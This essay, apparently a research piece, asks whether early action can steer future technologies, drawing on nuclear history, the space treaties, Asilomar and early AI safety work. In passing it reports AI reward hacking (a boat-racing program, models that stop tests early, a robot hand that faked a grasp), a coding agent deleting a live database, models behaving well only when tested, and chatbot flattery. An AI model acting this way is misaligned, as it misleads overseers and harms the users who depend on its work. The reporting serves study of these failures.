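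The same reader pointed out that some problems need only one breakthrough, such as the idea behind public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Doubling the number of independent teams looking for it roughly doubles the chance of success, as long as that chance is small. Hanson's advice to save resources for later suits such problems much better than ones that require a long sequence of steps.

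These are intuitions, and nobody in the discussion measured how long alignment research must take. Even if Wei Dai is right that it is slow, an early start helps only with some problems. Suppose the technology will arrive in 50 years, and people who wait for a warning will have 10 years to work. Starting today then makes the difference only for problems that take between 10 and 50 years, because shorter ones can wait and longer ones will remain unsolved either way. Philosophers have debated some questions for more than two thousand years, which suggests that the work is slow but also that a head start of a few decades may not be enough.

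In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord said that when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their bomber fleets, somebody eventually thought of sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thought people come up with ideas like this only after thinking about a problem for a long time.

The example supports an early start, but it also supports Hanson. Whoever had the idea knew what a bomber was, how large it was and what a spy plane could see. Someone who worried about long-range weapons in 1850 would have had more time to think, but would probably not have thought of using a saw. The example also doesn't show that each idea had to wait for an earlier one, since a larger group might have thought of the saw sooner.

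### Three early projects compared

Suppose a powerful new machine could take either of two forms. It might be a large system that one company runs in a guarded building, or a small program that millions of people copy onto their own computers. A funder can pay for one of three projects, each of which takes ten person-years:

- a switch that cuts the large system's power if it exceeds set limits
- a programme that trains engineers to test unfamiliar machines
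- a campaign for a law that makes whoever runs a machine pay for the harm it does

All three would be ready in time and would prevent the same amount of harm if they worked. The percentages below are invented.

| | Switch | Training | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the large system | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Fits the small program | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Not done anyway | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Effect lasts | 75% | 60% | 50% |
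| Chance of success with the large system | 27% | 15% | 21% |
| Chance of success with the small program | 0% | 12% | 7% |

The switch is easy to fit to the large system, but the company would probably install one anyway to protect itself. The switch cannot stop a program that runs on millions of computers. Some of the trained engineers will retire or change careers, but most of what they know about testing is useful for both systems. The law would be fairly easy to enforce against one company but much harder against millions of users, few of whom could pay for serious damage.

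It is hard to predict how long a legal principle will last. 80,000 Hours points out that the United States Constitution has survived while the population has grown more than a hundredfold. But France adopted its first written constitution two years after the American one took effect, and has had more than a dozen since.

If the two forms are equally likely, the projects are almost equally good. The switch and the training each have a 13.5 per cent chance of success, and the law has a 14 per cent chance. If the large system is 80 per cent likely, the switch has the best chance, at 21.6 per cent. If it is only 20 per cent likely, the training is best, at 12.6 per cent, and the switch falls to 5.4 per cent. Across this range, the training varies only between 12.6 and 14.4 per cent, so the funder can choose it safely without knowing much about the machine.

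The machine might also take a form that nobody has thought of. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of this, and a 25 per cent chance of each of the two known forms. The switch and the law would not fit an unforeseen machine, while the training has a 20 per cent chance of fitting it. The training then has a 9.75 per cent chance of success, compared with 7 per cent for the law and 6.75 per cent for the switch. The law may do even worse. 80,000 Hours warns that pushing for rules now could lock in worse ones than people would write later, although the danger is much smaller for cautious research that leaves the rules open.

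The projects also differ in whether they can wait. Hanson described how the designers of a nuclear plant check which struts might break and which pipes might burst, which they can do only once they have a particular design. Suppose the machine's form becomes clear three years before it arrives, and engineers can build the switch in two years. If they wait, they need to build it only if the large system is coming. If the two known forms are equally likely, waiting halves the expected work from ten person-years to five without reducing the chance of success.

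A training programme that takes ten years has to start before the form is known. The funder should therefore pay for the training first and leave the switch until the form is clear, when some graduates may be able to help build it.

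## Has anyone steered a technology before its form was settled?

In 1780, James Watt's engines were pumping water out of mines and Richard Arkwright's machines were spinning cotton in Derbyshire. An observant Englishman could see that industry was changing. But it is hard to say what he should have done to make the change turn out better for people alive today.

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned a common argument for working on AI. The argument is that the long-run future matters most, technology will change it a great deal, and AI will probably change it more than other technologies will, so working on AI is a good way to influence the future. Garfinkel accepted most of this but denied that the conclusion follows. Steel, electricity and the wheel all transformed the world, but he found it very difficult to imagine what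 an individual could have done early in their history to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect.

He therefore separated importance from leverage. To have leverage, people need to find something that could go "one way or the other", where the result will last and they can foresee whether it will be good or bad. Steam power could have failed this test despite its importance, either because it would have developed in much the same way whatever anyone did, or because later events would have erased the difference.

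In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel tried to think of something useful an eighteenth-century altruist could have done. The altruist might have helped a particular country take the lead, or helped inventions spread faster. But England's dominance had faded a good deal within 200 years, and Garfinkel doubted that one person, or even a large organisation, could have changed which country led. An ancient Greek who noticed that some eels give electric shocks would have had even less influence on nineteenth-century electrification.

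Garfinkel's example sets a very high standard because it requires a benefit more than two centuries later. He was speaking to people who care mainly about the distant future. Protecting the children in cotton mills didn't require looking that far ahead, and Parliament passed its first law for mill apprentices in 1802. A safety team also has an easier task, since its work only has to last until the technology arrives and for as long as the danger continues.

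Garfinkel still saw a case for working on AI. He thought there were at least plausible ways to help, and that fewer than a hundred people were working on them with the very long term in mind. He also allowed that people who start early may have more influence, because fewer people are thinking about the subject and it has not yet become a political fight.

### The Moon treaties

Governments negotiated treaties about the Moon in the 1960s and 1970s, and these directly test the intuition that nobody can usefully prepare for a lunar settlement.

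When the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, its drafters knew much about getting to the Moon. A Soviet probe had made a soft landing there the year before, and the United States was building the rocket that would carry people. The drafters also had a recent model, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which set aside territorial claims to another place without permanent residents. They did not know which country would land people on the Moon first, whether anyone would ever live there, or how large a part private companies would play.

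The treaty is short and consists largely of prohibitions. No country may claim the Moon or any other part of space as its territory, whether by declaring sovereignty or by occupying it. No country may put nuclear weapons in orbit or build military bases on the Moon. Governments must also authorise and supervise what their own companies do in space. Rules this broad don't depend much on what form activity in space takes. The ban on claims, for example, applies equally to a hut with six scientists and a town of six thousand people.

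Apollo 11 landed two and a half years later. The astronauts planted an American flag, which Congress declared that year to be a symbolic gesture and not a claim to territory. No country has claimed the Moon since, and as far as anyone knows, none has stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. The treaty's ban on orbital nuclear weapons fits Hanson's exception for weapons that rivals would do better to ban before building them. 80,000 Hours likewise argues that arms control may be easiest before anyone has built or tested the weapon.

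It is harder to say what would have happened without the treaty. Both superpowers had reasons to avoid a race for territory that either might lose, and the United Nations General Assembly had already adopted similar principles in 1963. The promise not to claim territory has also been easy to keep. No Apollo crew stayed on the Moon for much more than three days, so no government has yet had to give up anything valuable there.

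The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further. It described the Moon's resources as the "common heritage of mankind" and committed its members to setting up an international system for managing them when mining was "about to become feasible". This was close to what Hanson recommends, because it put off the details until people knew what mining would involve. But the biggest space powers stayed out. Fewer than 20 countries belong to the agreement, and none of them has sent a person into space on its own rocket.

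80,000 Hours suggests that countries may find it easier to agree about the distant future than about the next few years. A government cares less about gains it may not survive to enjoy, so it can be more generous with them. The Moon Agreement is evidence against this, because the great powers would not promise to share control of the Moon's resources even though nobody was about to mine them in 1979. The two treaties also required very different sacrifices. The Outer Space Treaty required each superpower to give up something it was afraid of losing to the other, while the Moon Agreement required the countries most likely to mine the Moon to share the benefits with countries that could not.

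Individual countries have since written their own rules. A 2015 US law recognises private property rights in space resources for American citizens and companies, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have also passed laws on space resources. In 2020, the United States launched the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring space that more than 40 countries have signed. The signatories reaffirm the 1967 treaty but hold that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. The accords also provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should avoid harmful interference. China and Russia have announced a rival lunar programme with its own rules.

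The ban on claims has lasted almost sixty years, but governments now disagree about what it covers. A company that owns the ice it digs up, in a zone that others avoid, has much of what a landowner has. 80,000 Hours also notes that, according to a recent United Nations agenda, existing agreements offer "only general guidance" on permanent settlement.

So a diplomat in 1967 could influence a future lunar settlement. Its founders will have to obey the treaty, reinterpret it or openly break it, which is more influence than the pessimistic intuition would predict. But rockets already existed in 1967, and the diplomat succeeded only with a few broad prohibitions. The attempt to decide who would profit failed. Nobody has settled on the Moon yet, so we still don't know whether the prohibitions will benefit a settlement.

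### Szilard and the chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, acted when people knew much less about the technology. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) records that his amendments that summer covered a chain carried by neutral particles, the critical mass it would need and its potential as an explosive. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, a neutral particle, only two years before. Szilard understood the principle of the bomb but knew very little about its form. He did not know which element would work, and nobody discovered fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei on which the bomb depends, until the end of 1938.

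Szilard asked the British War Office to keep the patent secret, and it refused. The Admiralty agreed in 1936, after he explained that the process could contribute to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

Szilard's purpose in seeking the patent is still unclear. A patent usually makes an invention more public, and in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the researcher Katja Grace asked a historian of nuclear secrecy how this one could have helped. Grace wrote a 72-page study of Szilard for MIRI but could not establish whether he wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that the patent did neither. MIRI cautioned that nobody had independently checked the study's conclusions.

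Fission made the danger much more concrete. From February 1939, Szilard urged other physicists to stop publishing results that might help Germany build a bomb. Under the proposed scheme, according to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, scientists would have sent their papers to journals as usual, so that they could later prove who had made a discovery first, and the editors would have held the papers back. Most American and British scientists in the field were receptive, and the editors of the major journals agreed.

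But some American physicists saw no need for secrecy, and Szilard's group failed to reach an agreement with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research. Joliot-Curie published a paper on how many neutrons fission releases, which let other physicists judge whether a chain reaction was likely. Nobody put the scheme into practice that year. Grace concluded that Joliot-Curie's paper had caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

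A single refusal can defeat this kind of secrecy. If 20 laboratories each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is 36 per cent.

Szilard kept trying, and by May 1940 physicists throughout the United States knew him as the leading advocate of secrecy. He and his allies had persuaded many important scientists and editors to support it. One result they held back was that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which is why Fermi could build his reactor from it. German physicists measured a less pure sample, decided that graphite would not work, and relied on scarce heavy water.

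Grace thought Szilard had probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Secrecy also drew Soviet attention to the American work. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

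While trying to slow Germany down, Szilard also tried to speed up American work. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, and Roosevelt set up an advisory committee on uranium. Grace doubted that the committee caused American work to accelerate later.

A German bomb passes Garfinkel's test fairly well. In 1939, Germany might or might not have gone on to build one, and a Nazi victory might have lasted. Szilard's predictions were remarkably good, but he had much less influence over events, and he could not foresee how the Americans would use their own bomb. Germany surrendered before the American bomb was ready. In July 1945, Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving the Japanese a chance to accept them.

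### Asilomar

Biologists had more success at restraining their own work. In 1972, Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria next. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected. Berg was somewhat annoyed, but he consulted his colleagues and called off the experiment.

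A year later, Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. The scientists who heard him voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. Baltimore (2022), who helped organise the later Asilomar conference, recalled in slides that the Academy was slow to respond, so Berg called a few people and formed a committee himself.

In July 1974, the committee asked scientists to suspend certain experiments voluntarily. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California, with some lawyers, journalists and officials, to decide whether to resume. They recommended resuming, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but deferred a few of the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the resulting guidelines a condition of its funding.

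In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) found that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, although nobody enforced it and some eminent biologists disagreed with it. Companies were not bound by the guidelines but followed them too. The authorities relaxed the rules as evidence came in, and by 2015 few constraints remained. Collingridge recommended this sort of decision, which the biologists could easily correct if they had been too cautious.

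Grace judged that the dangers were close to non-existent, so nobody knows how well the precautions would have worked against a real one. One precaution, a weakened strain of *E. coli* that supposedly could not survive in the wild, turned out to be hardier than its developers believed. She also pointed out that the value of a partial safeguard depends on the danger. If organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, better procedures might halve the rate. That would prevent half the harm if the organisms cause stomach ache, but it would delay the disaster by only about a month if the first escape would destroy civilisation.

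The guidelines' clearest benefit, which did not depend on the feared danger, was that they forced scientists from other fields to learn how to handle microbes. These scientists had been entering the subject quickly without any such training, and their methods shocked more experienced colleagues. But Baltimore thought that worry about artificial organisms had probably distracted people from natural ones, which he still considered more promising as weapons.

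Grace looked for preparations at Asilomar against any risk more than fifteen years away and found little sign of them, despite the conference's reputation as an example of very early action. Baltimore told her that the participants were fully occupied with what was already possible. They deliberately left human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel suggested genetic engineering as a field where people had discussed risks several decades before they would appear, though he said he did not know the case well. His interviewer, Howie Lempel, thought that some of the norms from the 1970s had lasted but had become outdated, and did not cover some experiments that many people now consider dangerous.

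The case therefore supports Hanson more than it supports people who want to start decades ahead. The biologists waited until they had a real method and a particular experiment to worry about, then agreed on rules within about three years. Baltimore did not know of anyone who had predicted the new method. Earlier work helped, but it was general. A previous conference had covered the risks of tumour viruses, and several organisers had been in contact with bioethicists who were already writing about genetic engineering.

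The biologists also had advantages that Szilard lacked. A laboratory that broke the moratorium would have created a risk in one place, whereas a physicist who published gave his result to every country at once. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could impose the guidelines on nearly everyone. The scientists feared that politicians would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves, and on the last night a law professor frightened them with a talk on legal liability. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach now, because fields are larger and competition and commercial pressure are stronger.

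### How much notice did they have?

None of these people acted centuries ahead, and the most complete success came when the risk was already present.

| Effort | Date | What it prepared for | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's patent | 1934 | The atomic bomb (1945) | 11 years |
| Szilard's secrecy campaign | 1939 | The atomic bomb (1945) | 6 years |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | People on the Moon (1969) | 2½ years |
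| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | A settlement on the Moon | At least 59 years |
| Moon Agreement | 1979 | Mining on the Moon | At least 46 years |
| Asilomar | 1975 | Experiments already possible | None |

Experts polled by 2014 thought that human-level AI was about 25 to 35 years away. Of the cases here, only the space treaties were written that far ahead of the technology, and they can't yet show whether steering it so early works, because space settlements and space mining don't exist. The cases don't support the idea that people in the year 1000 should have planned for nuclear war.

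Two cases count against the claim that people must wait until the form of a technology is settled. Szilard worked out the danger of a chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and diplomats banned claims to the Moon without knowing who would get there or why. But in both cases, people already had a theory or a machine that bore directly on the question. Szilard's early insight also did little good until the discovery of fission gave other physicists a reason to listen.

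H. G. Wells gave much longer notice, describing atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, 31 years before the first real ones. His bombs were small and burned indefinitely, making old battlefields uninhabitable, so he foresaw the danger but not the form the weapon would take. AI Impacts could not tell whether he meant the book as a warning. Szilard had read it by the time he filed his patent, so it may have had some influence on the history of nuclear weapons, though Wells could hardly have planned that.

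### Do early effects wash out?

*Lock-in* means that some feature of the world becomes very hard to change. People who hope to influence the distant future look for moments when this happens, and often cite the US Constitution or the outcome of the Second World War. Garfinkel was doubtful because, apart from the major religions, he could find few choices whose effects had lasted even hundreds of years, and in most of those cases nobody could have predicted which option would be better. It is hard to guess whether a locked-in feature will still be good after the rest of the world has changed dramatically.

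Some hasty decisions do last. Christopher Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, still believing he had reached Asia. Within fifteen months, Spain and Portugal signed a treaty at Tordesillas that divided the non-Christian world between them along a line in the Atlantic, though they had no map of the continent they were dividing. More than five centuries later, Brazilians speak Portuguese and most of their neighbours speak Spanish. The treaty easily passes the part of Garfinkel's test that concerns lasting effects, but the negotiators did not foresee modern Brazil or consult the people who already lived there.

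Even when an institution survives, its founders may get only part of what they wanted. Garfinkel guessed that the framers of the US Constitution would be horrified by much of the present system, such as the power of the presidency, but pleased that its branches are still separate. He also observed that states seem to have a half-life. Ancient Egypt was a great power for thousands of years, but its culture now has little effect on the world.

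A half-life is a simple way to model the sceptical argument that early effects *wash out*. Suppose each century brings an even chance that a war, a revolution or a new technology cancels the effect of some early rule. The rule then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of still mattering after ten centuries. On average, its effect lasts 144 years, and this figure hardly changes whether civilisation lasts ten thousand years or a billion. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has modelled attempts to improve the far future in a similar way, with a constant chance each year that some unrelated event cancels the effect.

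The philosopher William MacAskill answered the objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He accepts that history has been in constant flux but denies that it must remain so. He compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) compares the world to a windy putting green, where a golf ball rolls back and forth until it falls into a hole and stays there. The paper calls such a resting place a *persistent state* and gives human extinction as its first example.

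An effect has what MacAskill calls *persistent path-dependence* if history could easily have gone differently, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and people can predict whether it makes the future better or worse. These conditions are close to Garfinkel's, but MacAskill thinks events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to meet them.

MacAskill's reason is that powerful people have always died, and have been unable to choose the next generation's values or build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Advanced AI might remove these limits. A government that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last for ever could train an AI system to understand and enforce it, and store copies in many places in case of accidents. The government could also restart the original system from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted from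 their purpose. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means.

The same sceptics often make an exception for extinction because it is plainly permanent. MacAskill argues that this exception is weaker than it looks. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. If both chances are one half and independent, there is only a one-in-four chance that human extinction would leave the region empty. Someone who tries to prevent extinction is then mostly betting that people would use the future better than their replacements, but the sceptics say nobody can predict the quality of a distant civilisation.

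The average effect in the half-life example becomes much larger if lock-in is possible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the world settles into a lasting state 50 years from now, and that any rule still in force then stays in force for good. The rule has a 71 per cent chance of surviving the 50 years, and so about a 7 per cent chance of lasting as long as civilisation does. If civilisation continues for a million years, the average effect rises from 144 years to about 70,000.

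Almost all of the 70,000 years come from the assumed 10 per cent chance of a lasting state. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, it adds only about seven years. The gain also depends on the rule being good. If the rule is as likely to do harm as to do the same amount of good, the expected gain is zero, and even a 51 per cent chance of helping, with equal harm otherwise, brings it to only about 1,400 good years.

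Nobody has measured the chance of such a lasting state, and MacAskill's mechanisms rely on technology that nobody has built. He says he isn't confident. Garfinkel thought in 2018 that truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely any time soon. Two years later he allowed that if people gradually hand control to software, the values they put into it might be harder to change than traditional institutions. But he was unsure how much of what people do today would last until then.

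Even if MacAskill is right, early work matters only if it still has an effect when the lasting state begins. If that happens in 20 years, a rule with an even chance of surviving a century would have an 87 per cent chance of surviving until then. At the rate Cook and Corlouer guessed, influence over AI developers would have fallen to about 1 per cent of its original strength. Washing out is therefore a serious objection to early lobbying on either view, but a much weaker one to an early treaty.

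A coming lock-in can also be a reason to save money. Greaves and colleagues suggest a fund that pays out only when a good opportunity to shape the long-term future appears, such as the period before advanced AI is in widespread use. A funder who follows this advice has to recognise that period before it ends.

### The efforts nobody remembers

Historians learn about early efforts mainly when the danger turned out to be real or the people involved were famous, so Szilard, Asilomar and the Outer Space Treaty don't show that early efforts usually achieve something. If a chemist in 1910 warned a ministry about a weapon that never worked, probably no historian has read his letter.

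When historians miss failures, success can look much more common than it was. Suppose people made 110 serious attempts to prepare for distant technologies, and 10 succeeded. If historians know about every success but only one failure in 20, they have 15 cases to study, and two thirds of those are successes, even though only 9 per cent of all the attempts succeeded.

AI Impacts searched for efforts resembling early AI safety work. It looked for cases where people started at least fifteen years before they expected the danger, the danger was new, few eminent scientists were worried, and there was little chance to learn from mistakes. It listed four that fitted reasonably well, all concerning nuclear weapons and three of them Szilard's. Some fitted only loosely. For example, Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt just six years before the first bomb.

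The researchers asked whether such efforts are rare or tend to fail. Their list can't distinguish the two, because it would be short either way. The lack of successes is strong evidence against trying if thousands have tried and left no trace, but it is hardly evidence if few people have tried.

Successes can also be missing from the historical record. When a precaution works, people may decide that the danger was never real. If the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit prevented a war in 1975, historians could not record that war because it never happened. But some failures, such as ignoring the warnings about lead in petrol, are famous because they caused so much harm.

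Grace's choice of Szilard does allow a limited inference. Writers had already cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk, so he was close to the best case anyone could offer, and she still found that his efforts may have made little difference. But even a careful account of the best-documented case describes only one course of events. In his own history of the bomb, Ord (2022) warned that developing such a technology depends partly on chance and might not turn out the same way twice.

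For a fairer test, a historian could start with every warning about a future technology that a government received between, say, 1900 and 1950, and trace each one forward without knowing how it ended.

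## What became of early AI safety work?

We can come close to this kind of test with early AI safety work, because the field was once small enough for us to list most of what it did, including the failures. The years from about 2000 to 2017 are the most useful because language models like those behind ChatGPT did not exist yet. People working on safety had to guess what form AI would take, or choose work that didn't depend on its form.

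### MIRI's mathematics

According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in the subject. Technical research became its main work only in 2013.

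In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) agreed with sceptics that most of the work of making smarter-than-human systems safe was difficult or impossible to begin without working designs. So they looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would raise, and expected the answers to help whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred. They also preferred questions that few people were studying and that ordinary AI research might never answer.

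Since nobody knew how people would design advanced AI, Soares and Fallenstein wanted to supply basic theory for reasoning in general. Their model was the theory behind computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a perfect player would search the branching tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but Shannon's description helped programmers understand what their shortcuts were approximating.

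One of their problems was what probability a computer should assign to a mathematical claim it has not had time to check, such as that a very distant digit of pi is a 7. Ordinary probability theory is little help because it assumes the reasoner has already worked out every logical consequence of what she knows. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published an answer called logical induction, which treats probabilities as the market prices of shares that pay a dollar if a statement turns out to be true. The prices are reasonable if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If nobody has a quick way to calculate the digit of pi, a share in the claim that it is a 7 should eventually cost about ten cents. The method is far too slow for practical use.

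A reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong post about the paper, doubted that a useful theory of safety could be developed before the machines existed. The reader thought the two had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent results with the help of four technical advisers and eight outside academics. The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work as a whole to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method used to train today's language models.

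That judgement looks good so far, but the review wasn't a perfect test. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have enough time for discussion. The four advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who had just published a rival research agenda together. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, a third of the yearly sum it had considered. A year later, it increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, partly because a well-regarded machine-learning researcher had praised logical induction (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*).

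By then MIRI was moving on. In 2017 it began a largely unpublished programme to find new foundations for AI that would not rely on the usual way of training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the theory, the difficulty of the problem or MIRI's own execution. But he said progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive, so the same results might have justified continuing if he had thought AGI was a century away. His verdict did not cover MIRI's older mathematical agenda.

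The older agenda later lost its team as well. In a 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. Bourgon put policy and public communication ahead of research because he no longer expected anyone to find a technical solution in time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, the researcher Abram Demski (2024) reported that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team. By December 2025, MIRI had about seven people in communications and a team drafting an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

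In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought a later research push had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. The programme was meant to help engineers, so influencing discussion is a modest result. No leading AI company is known to use logical induction to train or check its models.

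Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky had once expected AGI to come from hand-written programs, and had hardly changed his argument when deep learning took over. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied that the architecture was never crucial to the argument. We can't predict which moves a strong chess program will make, but we can be confident that it will win.

This argument defends MIRI's warnings better than its research. Someone can warn us about the chess program without considering its moves, but has to consider them to beat it. Soares and Fallenstein had chosen problems that didn't depend on the form AI took, but their theory could help only if engineers had some way to apply it. Developers of neural networks train a system rather than write down how it reasons, and then struggle to find out what it has learned. A theory may be true of every ideal reasoner and still not help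 them decide which of a network's billions of numbers to change.

MIRI had picked neglected problems, so other people probably wouldn't have done the work. But the work was a poor fit for the technology that was eventually developed, at least up to 2026.

The indirect effects of MIRI's early work are easier to find. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing in depth about how to give machines the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did. Conversations with MIRI also helped persuade Open Philanthropy to make AI risk one of its main causes. But the funder thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being linked with it.

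### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The rival agenda was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published in June 2016. They assumed that future systems would resemble the machine learning of the day, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They described five ways such a program might cause accidents and illustrated each with an imaginary cleaning robot.

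| Problem | The robot's mistake | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round | In 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database |
| Reward hacking | It covers up a mess so that it can't see any dirt | Some language models cheat on the tests that grade their programs |
| Scalable oversight | It throws out a phone because nobody has time to check every item | Researchers look for ways to check work that is too long or too hard for people to check unaided |
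| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electric socket | Research continued mostly in robotics, since language models first learn from existing text |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits from an office on a factory floor | The problem already had a large literature, and still does |

Later in 2016, OpenAI published a real case of reward hacking. It had trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. The program found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

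Language models have since done much the same with computer code. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes a model being trained to write programs that pass a set of tests. The model sometimes learned to make a program stop before all the tests had run. The 2016 paper's example was a robot with a mop, but its description of the problem fits this model well.

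The problem was older than the paper, though. Soares and Fallenstein had cited a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design a circuit that produced a regular signal. Instead, it turned part of the circuit board into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Even without a warning in 2016, engineers would likely have noticed when a model cheated on its tests.

The paper's main contribution was probably to get more machine-learning researchers to take such problems seriously and to suggest experiments they could run right away. Ord would call this course setting. It may have saved the field a few years, though nobody has measured this. The paper was less helpful with systems that behave well only when they can tell they are being tested, which later became a major worry.

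### Learning from comparisons

If people can't write down exactly what they want, they may still recognise it when they see it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind turned this idea into a training method:

1. A program acts in a simulated world, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and chooses the better one.
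3. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
4. The first program learns to behave in ways that earn high scores, and the person compares new clips.

If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two clips, the method assumes that the probability of a person preferring A is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. The reward model adjusts its scores until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible.

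The method needed little human effort, as people judged less than 1 per cent of what the programs did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. For a set of standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced results close to those of a reward written by programmers. For Atari games, 5,500 comparisons produced more mixed results.

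OpenAI also reported a failure of the method, which rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

None of these experiments used a language model, but the method can also be applied to text because it requires only that people can compare two pieces of behaviour. OpenAI applied it to GPT-2 in 2019 and to summarising online posts in 2020. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues used it to train InstructGPT, with judgements from about 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year.

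Preference learning has since become a standard part of training chatbots, although companies now often use other AI models to make the comparisons. It is the clearest example of technical safety work done by 2017 that people went on to use.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" probably brought forward the method of training AI from human preferences by a few years at most. Christiano and colleagues said they were following the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and others, who had trained programs this way several years earlier. Christiano's team scaled the approach up to deep learning, and companies would have had a strong commercial reason to do the same as language models improved.

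Whether it made AI safer is less clear. InstructGPT followed instructions much better than GPT-3 and, on some tasks, invented facts about half as often. But some chatbots tell users what they want to hear, which resembles the robot hand's trick. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered people excessively, and said that a new reward based on users' approval might have contributed.

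### Did safety research speed up the race?

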